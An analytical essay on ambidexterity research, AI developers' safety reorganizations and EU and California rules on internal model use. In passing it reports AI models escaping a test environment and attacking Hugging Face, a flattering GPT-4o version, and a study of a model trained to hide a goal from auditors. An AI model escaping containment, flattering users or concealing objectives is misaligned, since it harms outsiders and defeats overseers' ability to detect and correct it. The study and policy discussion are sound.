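Junni and colleagues' meta-analysis, *Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance* (2013), pooled the results of many studies and found that the link between ambidexterity and performance depended heavily on what researchers studied and how. The link was stronger outside manufacturing and at higher organizational levels, such as whole companies. It was also stronger when researchers measured people's perceptions of performance or collected data at a single point in time. Those two methods are among the weaker ways to show that ambidexterity helps, so the pattern should lower confidence in the more impressive results.

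Kerry and DeSimone (2019), in *Learning Organizational Ambidexterity*, give the corrected overall correlation from that meta-analysis as 0.06, which accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in performance.

Kerry and DeSimone blamed much of the weakness on the measures. They argued that exploration and exploitation should reinforce each other, but that the usual statistics treat the two as competing or unrelated. They reanalyzed 50 studies with a method that estimates how much of performance the two activities explain jointly, and found that this shared part was larger than the part either explained alone. The result fits their argument, but it would also appear if well-managed companies tended to be good at both, and data from one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations.

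*Structural and contextual approaches to ambidexterity* (Fourné, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) pooled 114 studies covering 33,492 organizations. It found that separate units helped companies of every size balance exploration and exploitation, especially in high-technology settings, but that service companies benefited from avoiding separation. An AI developer that sells access to its models is a high-technology company and arguably also a service company, so these average results conflict in its case.

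### Does ambidexterity cause success?

Even if the correlation between ambidexterity and success is accurate, success could be the cause. A profitable company can afford research that may never pay off, and a growing one can hire people for both kinds of work.

Studies that follow the same companies for years are the best reply. Uotila and colleagues (2009), as excerpted by the blogger takanorikashino (2015) in *Journal Articles*, used data from 1989 to 2004 on 279 manufacturing companies in the S&P 500. Financial performance rose with the share of exploration up to a point and then fell. About 80% of the companies explored less than the best amount, which agrees with March's prediction that companies neglect exploration. The study is observational and covers only large American manufacturers, and the amount of exploration that is best for a company's financial performance may not be best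 for anyone else.

Survivor bias is harder to remove. Researchers mostly study companies that still exist, and they can't survey those that tried to do two things at once and went bankrupt. Organizational ecologists go further, arguing that today's companies are products of natural selection and survive largely by luck, as Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013) describes their view. On that view, Ciba Vision's managers may have been lucky, and their methods may have mattered little.

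O'Reilly and Tushman can answer that some companies did better after changing their design, which would not be expected from luck alone. This is a fair point against the strongest form of the ecologists' view, but it rests on the eight projects already described and a few well-chosen cases. *Managing the tensions between exploration and exploitation*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies, notes that researchers have accounted for time in many different ways, which leaves unclear how time affects the link between ambidexterity and performance. Even if the link proved stronger in older companies, survivor bias could be the reason, because attempting both exploration and exploitation might ruin some companies early and leave only the successful ones to be studied.

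Growth and survival are also different outcomes. Hill reports that O'Reilly and Tushman insisted in 2013 that ambidexterity is about survival, yet many of the studies measure growth or profit over a few years. Kerry and DeSimone cite stock-market research in which the longest-lived companies usually underperformed the market average at any given time. A study of sales growth could therefore miss the benefit that the theory predicts.

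The effect may also be indirect. In *Ambidexterity and innovation*, Marin Idarraga, Hurtado González and colleagues combined 330 studies and disputed the assumption that ambidexterity improves performance directly, arguing that it does so through innovation. If so, a company could run a good laboratory and an efficient factory and still gain little if the combination produced nothing new.

Another complaint is that the word "ambidexterity" now covers almost any tension in management. Scholars have applied it to the tension between low cost and distinctive products, and between global efficiency and local needs. Even alignment and adaptability only roughly match exploitation and exploration, since a company can respond quickly to its market without doing any research. O'Reilly and Tushman themselves warned in 2013 that ambidexterity could become a "catch-all phrase", and asked scholars to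 return to March's problem. That same year, Birkinshaw and Kamini Gupta proposed focusing instead on how managers choose between competing objectives. Either change would help, because meta-analyses now average studies that measured different things, which may account for some of the mixed results.

### The people who run innovation labs

Gibert and BenMahmoud-Jouini (2025), in *‘I’d Give My Right Arm to Be Ambidextrous’*, found that managers of innovation labs make many of the hard choices that writing on structural ambidexterity usually assigns to the senior team. They followed four labs in large European companies for 8 to 20 months each, conducting 86 interviews and observing 52 meetings.

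All four companies had set up their labs to do something different from the rest of the business. Executives soon asked for projects that fitted current strategy, and at one company they also wanted assurance that new products would not take sales from old ones. Nobody had agreed in advance how to judge a lab, so executives used the measures they knew, such as expected profit. Some managers needed money to find out whether a project would be profitable, but executives wanted evidence that it would be before funding it.

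One lab, which worked on services for "smart cities", kept exploring but accepted the company's ordinary performance measures. It scored badly on them, and the company closed it. Another lab yielded to the company on both its mission and its performance measures. The same week the chief executive said that robotics was no longer strategic, the lab's manager told a colleague to abandon a robotics project or take it elsewhere. The lab ended up promoting a culture of innovation instead of looking for new business.

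The third lab defended its independence throughout, and some of its projects proved sound. But they were so far from the main business that no existing unit took them on. The company created a new unit for one project and shelved or spun off the others.

Only the fourth lab passed several projects to existing units. Like the others, it defended its independence at first, but it later appointed two employees as contacts for the business units, and its managers invited executives to a workshop where they agreed on how to judge the lab's work. This resembles Duncan's change of structure partway through a project, but within a structural design. Four cases can't establish that the approach works in general, and the fourth company already had the strongest tradition of technical exploration.

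Measures such as expected profit would probably suit research on hazards even less, since its most valuable result may be a delayed launch.

### Why the results do not carry over to safety

Studies of ambidexterity measure innovation, growth, profit or managers' opinions of performance. O'Reilly and Tushman, Gibson and Birkinshaw, and He and Wong did not count accidents, near misses or harm to outsiders, so pooling such studies can't provide evidence about those outcomes.

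Success on these measures can come at the expense of safety. In O'Reilly and Tushman's comparison, a project abandoned because it was dangerous would probably have counted as a failure. Gibson and Birkinshaw's adaptability scale gives credit for management systems that respond quickly to the market, so a unit that waived its release gates to launch sooner might score well on it. Early launches can also raise sales growth.

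The methods that join separate units have a similar drawback. Curley dismissed 40% of *USA Today*'s executive team and tied the shared bonus to growth, and O'Reilly and Tushman concluded that companies can't tolerate resistance at the top. That may be sound advice for a newspaper moving online, but in a company with a hazardous product, the executive who resists may be the one who knows about the hazard, and a shared growth bonus gives everyone else a reason to discount the warning. The same danger appeared in March's simulation, where an organization that converted its dissenters quickly usually learned less from them.

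Ambidexterity might still help with safety. Gibson and Birkinshaw asked in their questionnaire whether colleagues readily shared information that others needed, and whether they treated a failure after a good effort as something to learn from. People trying to prevent accidents want colleagues to do both. A senior team that regularly hears from both researchers and product staff could also learn of a hazard sooner than one that hears only from product staff. These expectations are reasonable, but the performance studies don't test them.

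A suitable test would compare similar sites in a hazardous industry, such as chemical plants, that divide exploration and exploitation differently, and would follow their safety records for years. It would also have to account for differences in how freely staff report problems, since a plant where they report openly may record more near misses than a more dangerous plant where they keep problems to themselves.

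## How AI developers arrange research, product and safety work

AI developers would be hard to study that way because they reorganize so often. Google has changed the boundary between its AI research and products several times since 2023. OpenAI put its safety staff under a research executive in July 2026, and within weeks the company and the *Financial Times* disagreed about whether one of its safety teams still existed.

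Few developers match a single form of ambidexterity. A company may keep research in a separate unit while many people in that unit do both research and product work.

### Google

In 2012 three Google researchers, Alfred Spector, Peter Norvig and Slav Petrov, described the company's "hybrid approach to research". Google's researchers worked in or near engineering teams, wrote code that ran in products, and tested ideas on live services. The company wanted to avoid having a laboratory that invented things and then had to persuade a product group to adopt them. This was close to contextual ambidexterity, since the same people explored and exploited. But Gibson and Birkinshaw envisaged each employee deciding daily how to divide their time, whereas Google left the balance mostly to teams.

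DeepMind was a clearer case of structural ambidexterity. Google bought the London company in 2014 and let it keep its own leadership and long-term research program. A second AI group, Google Brain, worked in California, closer to the products. In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge the two as Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and that the group's research would contribute to its next products. In *Announcing Google DeepMind*, Hassabis (2023) reminded staff that many people had considered general AI far-fetched science fiction when DeepMind began in 2010. By 2023 Google needed the same line of research to compete with ChatGPT.

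A year later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved all the remaining teams that built large models into Google DeepMind. He wrote in *Building for our AI future* that this would concentrate the most compute-intensive work in one place and give product divisions a single point of access to the models. Google Research stayed separate, responsible for computing systems, basic machine learning and applied science. Google therefore still had a structural division, but it now separated large models from other computer science, with both exploration and exploitation of the large models on the same side.

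In June 2024, Bloomberg Businessweek interviewed about two dozen Google employees and found that the merged group was having early difficulty combining research with commercial work, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products*.

That October Google moved the Gemini app's product team into its research laboratory, Google DeepMind. In *The AI opportunity*, Google said the move would improve feedback, speed up the deployment of new models in the app, and make post-training more efficient. All of these help the product. Better feedback could also help safety, because reports of harm can come through the same channels as complaints about slow answers. But someone has to look for those reports, and a company can easily misinterpret the feedback it collects, as the GPT-4o episode showed.

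Google also began to combine research and product work in one person's job. In June 2025 it made DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, its "chief AI architect" as well. *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (Reuters, 2025) described the post as leading future AI-powered products. In August 2026 Kavukcuoglu took over Google DeepMind. His job covers Gemini model development, frontier research, and the app and developer teams, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis gave up day-to-day management and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Jeff Dean, who had helped found Google Brain, left to start a new company.

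Many disputes over Gemini that O'Reilly and Tushman would leave to the whole company's senior team now reach Kavukcuoglu first. Kavukcuoglu has to weigh research that may take years against an app with more than 950 million monthly users, and March's argument suggests that the app will produce the more persuasive evidence. Pichai still outranks Kavukcuoglu and could correct the balance, but Pichai asked in his memo for faster progress on both.

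Some staff regarded the change as a loss of independence. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, told Fortune (2026) that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in California and that the rest of the company was partly absorbing the lab. One called the change a small step in a continuing trend. Three engineers are too few to represent the whole lab, but the transfers since 2023 fit their description.

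### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta began with a design much like O'Reilly and Tushman's. In 2013 it founded a laboratory, FAIR, under the computer scientist Yann LeCun. FAIR's researchers chose long-term problems and published freely, while other groups built AI features for Facebook and Instagram. In 2025 Meta put FAIR into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, alongside a product group, an infrastructure group and TBD Lab, which trains Meta's largest models. One executive, Alexandr Wang, took charge of all four.

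Formally, this is still structural ambidexterity, but the two activities compete most inside TBD Lab, which both searches for better ways to train models and produces the models that Meta's products need. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division but spared TBD Lab. Wang told staff that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. The following month, LeCun announced plans to leave. The cuts resemble the drift away from work with distant returns that March described, although Meta had also hired heavily that year and might have cut jobs anyway.

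OpenAI has a research organization under its chief research officer, Mark Chen. It had a separate applications business under Fidji Simo until July 2026, when Simo stepped down for health reasons. This too looks like structural separation, but the work isn't separate when both organizations depend on the same checkpoint, as they did with GPT-4o. Each round of post-training on that model was both an experiment on its behavior and a change to a product that millions of people were using.

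In 2026 OpenAI's leaders focused the company on its existing business. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT, and the company closed its video app, Sora. When the chief revenue officer left in August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the successor would turn what the company had learned into "repeatable execution" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*, 2026). This is exploitation in March's sense. However, Sora was itself a product, so its closure narrowed OpenAI's product range but is little evidence of how much the company spent on research.

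Anthropic mixes the forms more openly. Dianne Penn's combined research and product job there also covers Labs, which builds experimental products. Labs is a separate unit for exploration, as in the structural design, but it explores uses for models rather than the science of training them. Safety staff are also spread across the company. Alignment researchers study models during training, while a safeguards team works on protections for released models. In 2025 the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, was part of the company's policy division.

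### xAI and Safe Superintelligence

Elon Musk tried to remove the distinction between research and engineering at his company xAI. In July 2025 he announced that xAI was abolishing the title "researcher", which he called a relic of academia and a disguised way of ranking engineers in two tiers. "There are only engineers," he wrote. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI in February 2026.

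A single job title is compatible with contextual ambidexterity, because everyone may be expected both to try new things and to make them work. Gibson and Birkinshaw would ask whether managers reward both. If promotion depends on shipping, people with the title of engineer will concentrate on engineering, and exploration may disappear without anyone deciding to stop it. The separate researcher title also helped outsiders and new colleagues see whose job it was to doubt a result. But abolishing it could help if engineers had been ignoring hazards because they assumed researchers would deal with them.

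Safe Superintelligence, by contrast, started without a product and did only what organization theory calls exploration. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said that a safe superintelligence would be the company's only goal and its first product, and that this would protect their work from short-term commercial pressure.

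If Safe Superintelligence eventually sells a product, it will be practicing sequential ambidexterity with a single, very late switch from research to product. Waiting spares it years of pressure from customers, though investors can still exert pressure. It also loses years of practice at running a product safely, and the switch is where Duncan's design is most likely to fail. Sutskever seemed to recognize part of this problem in a November 2025 interview, when he said that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because people need to see powerful AI to understand it.

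### OpenAI's safety reorganization

Besides research and product groups, AI developers have to organize safety staff, who at OpenAI belonged to several teams. Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety committee, put the number of safety staff at about 200, according to The Verge's running account, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Safety Systems worked on guardrails and evaluations, and Preparedness worked on the company's framework for severe risks. An alignment team helped train models in line with human values, a policy team wrote the Model Spec, and others carried out investigations.

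In July 2026 Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had run Safety Systems since 2024, left the company. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reported to Glaese. The newsletter aidatumpoint pointed out in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* that Glaese reports to Chen.

Chen's memo, which WIRED obtained, said that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which increased the demands on safety staff. Chen wanted safety work to have an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. If a safety team has only a few days between a finished model and its launch, joining the work during training is a sensible response, though the developer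 could also lengthen that interval.

OpenAI had now placed its safety organization under a research leader twice in less than two years. The company had also closed several other teams. In 2023 it promised a fifth of its computing power to Superalignment, a team looking for ways to control AI more capable than people, and it dissolved the team in May 2024. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, wrote when he left that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

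The closed teams did different work, though critics often treat the closures as a single pattern. Superalignment did basic research with distant benefits, which is what March would expect a company to neglect. Preparedness did something closer to operational checks on models nearing release, and the argument for keeping it separate doesn't depend on what happens to a research program.

In August 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson denied the report in a statement added to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but the *Financial Times* did not withdraw it. The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks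 and for AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain as head of safety.

In both accounts, senior people are responsible for separate subjects. The accounts differ mainly on whether those people still form a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, stayed at OpenAI but moved to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. No one seems to have lost a job. On either account, the person directly above the subject leaders now also runs the rest of Safety Systems.

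Under the version of the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviewed the evidence and made recommendations, and the company's leadership decided. That spring, an OpenAI spokesperson was already describing preparedness work as spread across several teams. TNW's claim that a named team had previously owned the decision to declare a model dangerous oversimplifies this arrangement. TNW also argued that the decision now belonged to people inside the teams shipping the product, but OpenAI contradicted this in its statement, which placed the subject leaders under the head of safety.

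In early August, a week or two after the reorganization, OpenAI slowed work on its next model because the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had reached what the company called a critical threshold. Supporters of the new structure can fairly cite this decision in its favor, but OpenAI has not said who made it, and staff were probably still relying on tests and thresholds that the old team had designed.

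### Google's responsibility team

Google's safety reorganization separated a responsibility team of roughly 90 from the people who build models. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that the team would move in early September from DeepMind to the global affairs division, which handles lobbying and public policy.

The team tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied the psychological effects of chatbots on users. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which summarizes *Wall Street Journal* reporting, describes team members' fears that their research would become less independent and that they would see less of what Gemini's developers were doing and no longer know which questions to ask. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind,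 and Google refused.

Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety, and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on models and products. A central team can also look at Search or Android, where the hazards may come from how they use Gemini. But in April 2024 Google had moved responsible-AI teams in the opposite direction, from Google Research into DeepMind, which Pichai said would bring them nearer to the people building the models. It sent other responsibility teams to a central trust and safety group at about the same time, so it was already using both arrangements.

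Google had tried something similar in 2022, when it moved an ethics review team, RESIN, into the compliance unit of global affairs. The company described the move as more centralized governance. WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that some members feared their work would shift from preventing harm to consumers toward protecting Google. Google later split up the team. This history makes the worries of 2026 easier to understand, but it doesn't show that the 2022 move made any product more dangerous.

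Safety and policy staff can also share a boss inside a laboratory. At Google DeepMind, one executive oversees the legal, public policy, and frontier safety and governance teams, according to Stanford's short biography *Tom Lue*. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team also worked from a policy division. Being in a policy division can help a safety team publish its findings and brief governments. The arrangement is risky when the same executive must defend the company in public and decide how seriously to take evidence that would embarrass it.

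### The case for embedding safety staff

Suppose Heron's post-training team wants to add a reward signal based on users' ratings. A safety researcher who works with the team can object before training starts, when changing the plan takes an afternoon, and can suggest a different signal. A separate group may not see the model until it is finished, after the company has spent millions of dollars on it and told customers when to expect it. By then, the group can do little except approve, delay or refuse its release.

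Some hazards are hard to find from outside. Anthropic's login fault came from the practice tasks used in training, and someone who saw only the finished model's answers might have noticed an odd habit without discovering its source. A 2025 Anthropic study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, provides some direct evidence. Researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This result is consistent with the case for embedding, but because only one team lacked that access, it might partly reflect the people involved.

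A separate safety team could also write excellent reports for years without anyone acting on its warnings, especially if engineers regard its members as outsiders who don't understand the system. Gibert and BenMahmoud-Jouini saw a similar problem in the innovation lab that guarded its independence and then found no business unit willing to take on its projects.

### The case for keeping them separate

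OpenAI's safety staff now report, through Glaese, to Chen, who also leads the people who want to train and improve the next model. The safety staff's pay and promotion may depend on someone whose success depends on that model. Even if nobody suppresses a warning, a researcher who knows that the launch is important to the boss may test a little less or describe an ambiguous result a little more gently. Critics of the merger similarly argued in TNW that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product.

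March's finding about fast socialization is another reason, besides careers, to keep safety staff separate from a model's developers. Safety staff who spend every day with the developers will learn a great deal but also pick up their assumptions about which results are normal. A separate group absorbs those assumptions more slowly, so it can correct them for longer.

Someone also needs to compare test results across subjects. Heron might fall just short of the danger threshold for cyberattacks in one team's tests and just short of the threshold for self-improvement in another's. Each team could reasonably approve it. But a model that can improve itself may not stay below the cyber threshold for long, and only someone who has seen both results is likely to worry about that. At OpenAI, this task appears to fall first to Jain. An executive can do it, but a team with dedicated time would be less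 likely to miss something during a busy month.

The flattering version of GPT-4o can support either argument. Bringing the research on emotional reliance into the launch process sooner might have prevented the mistake. However, the expert testers already had access to the model but lacked influence over the launch decision.

These advantages trade off against each other. The chance that a hazard changes what the company does is the chance that safety staff find it in time multiplied by the chance that the company acts on their warning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a separate team finds 50% of hazards and the company acts on 80% of its warnings. The company then acts on 40% of all hazards (0.5 × 0.8). An embedded team that finds 80% of hazards does better only if the company acts on more than half of its warnings, since 0.8 × 0.5 is also 40%. If embedding lowers that share to 40%,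 the company acts on only 32% of all hazards (0.8 × 0.4), even though the team finds more of them.

A company can decide safety staff's access to developers separately from their reporting lines. Safety staff could work beside the developers every day while an executive outside research sets their pay and hears their objections. The drawback is that developers may be guarded around colleagues who report elsewhere. Google's plan could have the reverse effect. If the team's members are right, they will lose daily contact with Gemini's developers, and their new boss will also have a reason, though a different one, to dislike bad news.

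### What evidence would favor either arrangement

An organization chart gives little information about d or a, but a company's records could give more. Comparing the date safety staff first saw a model with its training and launch dates would show whether embedding brings them in earlier. A log of their warnings would show how many led to a change, who overruled the rest, and which of the overruled warnings later proved correct. If embedded staff at OpenAI raised more concerns during training and the company acted on as large a share as before, Chen's case would be strong. If they raised concerns more often but changes did not become more frequent, the evidence would favor the critics.

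Companies could measure detection more directly by training several models with known defects and giving them to an embedded team and a separate one, with equal time and computing power. To test whether detected faults affect launch decisions, they would have to let a planted fault reach a real launch meeting without telling the people who run it that the fault was planted. That is harder to arrange, though hospitals and airports do run unannounced drills.

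Google's reorganization allows a rare before-and-after comparison. The company decided which staff would move and refused requests to stay, so the people most worried about access couldn't opt out. Researchers with access to Google's records could compare how early the transferred team received new models, and how many serious problems it found, in the year before and the year after September 2026. Comparing that team with safety teams that stayed in DeepMind would help separate the effect of the move from the effect of changes in the models. Even then, a fall in the number of problems found could be due to better models rather than the move.

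Public evidence is weaker. TNW proposed watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause or someone else discovers it. That would give some indication of the company's candor, but if it never pauses, its models may be safe or its tests may be poor. Departures are ambiguous too. Gizmodo noted that Josh Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, resigned within days of Heidecke's exit, and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year. But Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI by then in 2026, many of them from finance, sales or product. Attributing the safety departures to the reorganization would require knowing whether safety staff left at a higher rate than their colleagues, and what reasons they gave when free to speak.

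## When research becomes deployment

A company's safety staff need to know when a model stops being an experiment, because many checks and legal duties begin then. Companies and lawmakers use four markers for that moment: public access, payment or marketing, use inside the company, and the model's ability to act on outside systems. A model can meet one marker long before another. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

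Public access is the easiest marker of deployment to observe, but a company can depend on a model for years without releasing it. Payment is also easy to observe, but free chatbots can reach millions of people without it. Use inside the company starts earlier but is hard to date. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, observe that staff may go from trying a model to relying on it without any single event that counts as deployment. Anthropic, for example, gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training, and more people used them over time.

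A model's ability to act on outside systems includes running code, sending messages and logging in to other people's computers. This ability indicates danger more directly than a price does, because a model without such tools can harm outsiders only through what people do with its answers. A researcher can also change it in an afternoon by connecting an experimental model to the internet.

### "Research preview" and "experimental"

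OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a "research preview". In the launch post, OpenAI (2022) said it wanted users' feedback and hoped to learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses, and that use would be free during the preview. Sam Altman called it an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. But the company also described the release as a step in its "iterative deployment" of AI, as VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* reported the same day.

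When OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", it was collecting information about a model it did not fully understand. It was also giving the public a working chatbot that it had already trained to refuse inappropriate requests. The label gave people fair warning to expect mistakes, but anyone with an account could use ChatGPT for whatever they liked. ChatGPT began as research if deployment starts when users pay, but OpenAI deployed it on the first day if public access is enough.

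Google's "experimental" label influenced when the company published safety information. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model, without publishing a model card, a short document on a model's limitations and safety tests. Critics told Fortune (2025) that this broke commitments Google had made to the US government and at an international summit in 2024.

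Google published the six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on April 16, about three weeks after the model's launch. A spokesperson told Fortune that it was "inaccurate" to suggest the company had gone back on its commitments, and said that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version became fully available. According to Gülen's *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (2025), Google wrote such reports only for models it considered past the experimental stage. In the card, Google also promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, still found the card's safety information "meager".

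Google's policy has some merit, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing for three weeks after launch. The company was still changing the model and released a new version about six weeks after the first, so a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date. Google could still have published a short report at launch. People can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one, and Google alone decides when a model stops being experimental.

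The labels were also hard to follow. The April card called the model a "Preview". After the new version appeared in May, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* renamed the March version "Experimental (03-25)" to distinguish the two. According to a footnote in Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index of these documents, Google released the earlier Gemini 2.0 Pro only as an experimental model. Under the policy Gülen described, such a model would never get a technical report, however many people had used it.

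### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service, but it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

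The exemption in Article 2(6) therefore depends on a model's purpose, while the one in Article 2(8) depends on whether the model has been put to use. If a team studies deception by training a small copy of Heron to deceive people, the copy can stay outside the Act as long as the team uses it only for science. The full-sized Heron is outside the Act while the company is training it, but loses that exemption when the company puts it to use.

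Much of the research at AI developers is meant to improve products. The EU AI Act excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, but Recital 25 in its preamble states that any other AI system used in research and development remains subject to the Act. Pistillo, Kwon and Casper all conclude that a company cannot claim this exclusion for a model that helps it build its next commercial model.

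The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's law on chemicals. That law treats research as scientific when it takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year. Work in a pilot plant or on improving a production process counts as product research. By analogy, training a small deceptive model in a closed environment would be scientific research, while looking for ways to use computer chips more efficiently would be product research.

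The analogy works only for clear cases. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous but still scientific, so a project's size doesn't determine whether it is research. Purpose is also a weak guide, because a study of how models work internally may later improve a product. The EU's data protection law interprets scientific research broadly to include applied and privately funded work. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the EU's AI Act often fails to account for how AI researchers work.

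### Whether the Act covers internal use

Under the Act, a provider can put an AI system into service by supplying it "for own use", which seems to include a tool for the provider's own staff. But the duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation, adversarial testing and incident reports, begin when the provider places the model on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.

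According to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a legal analysis published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, these definitions together leave unreleased test models outside the Act's duties for models. On this reading, a company could run a very dangerous model in its laboratory without having to give the EU any documentation about it.

Pistillo reaches a different result through Recital 97, as do Kwon and Casper. Under the recital, a model counts as being on the market when its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. A model usually needs tools, permissions and other software before it can do useful work, so most models in serious internal use would meet this condition. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, also warns companies not to assume a model is outside the Act because they have kept it in-house.

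But under Recital 97, the duties don't apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General FAQ* accordingly counts a model as on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to such a product or service, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. The Commission will base its enforcement on this interpretation, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding one.

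The broader reading is persuasive for a coding agent that writes the software customers use. It is weaker for a model that a few researchers are testing in a sandbox, because the developer may not have put it into service at all. A court might also resist relying so heavily on a recital, since EU judges use recitals to interpret a law's articles but not to override them. A company that kept a model, its users and its output outside the EU would have a much better case for exemption.

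### The EU code of practice and enforcement

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass that threshold, so it may have to report the model before training has finished.

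Under Measure 1.2, companies that sign the code assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's lifecycle, including development. Under Measure 4.2, they continue to develop, release or use the model only if they find those risks acceptable. They must also report serious incidents at any stage. The code therefore applies operational safety discipline to research, but each company sets the level of risk it will accept.

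These duties apply only to models that the Act already covers. A company that intends to sell Heron must assess it during training, but the code cannot by itself extend the Act to a model that will never leave the company. The Commission had promised to explain how the duties work during development, but according to Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), its guidelines contain no significant explanation.

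Even when the code applies, regulators may see little of an internal model. Kwon and Casper say regulators would mainly receive the company's general description of its safety process, because the detailed Model Report is due only when the company places a model on the market. This conflicts somewhat with Kwon and Casper's own reading of Recital 97. If building Heron into an internal agent places Heron on the market, the company arguably owes a Model Report too.

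The Commission has had the power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can evaluate models, restrict their market access and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Euronews reported in October that the office had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents that summer, including the July attack on Hugging Face by an OpenAI model under test. The companies had volunteered documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to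 OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). By late November the Commission wanted more detail on the number of incidents and on how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

These requests do not settle whether the Act applies to a model under test, and lawyers disagree about it. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Herbosch (2026) argues that the July incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

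### Internal use in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly mentions internal use. Its strictest duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 operations. A developer that reached the same abilities with less computing power would fall outside the law.

SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. Before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must publish a transparency report. Internal use does not require one, but a large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The framework must also explain how the developer reviews those assessments before it deploys a model or decides to "use it extensively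 internally" (quoted in Mayer Brown, 2025).

The law does not define "extensively". The word could refer to the number of staff who use a model, the hours it runs, the computing power it uses or how much the company relies on its work. If twelve researchers ran thousands of copies of a model day and night, their use would be extensive in hours and computing power but not in number of staff.

A large developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its internal-use risk assessments, normally every three months. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have made those assessments public, but lawmakers made the summaries confidential. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to cases that cause actual harm, which leaves out some near misses. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but the office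 receives summaries without the underlying test data and has no independent way to check them.

Another difficulty is that models can change between summaries. Kwon and Casper give the example of a model that a company assesses in January and then fine-tunes every day in February, while staff connect it to new tools. By March it may be able to do much more, even though the company judged each change too small to disclose.

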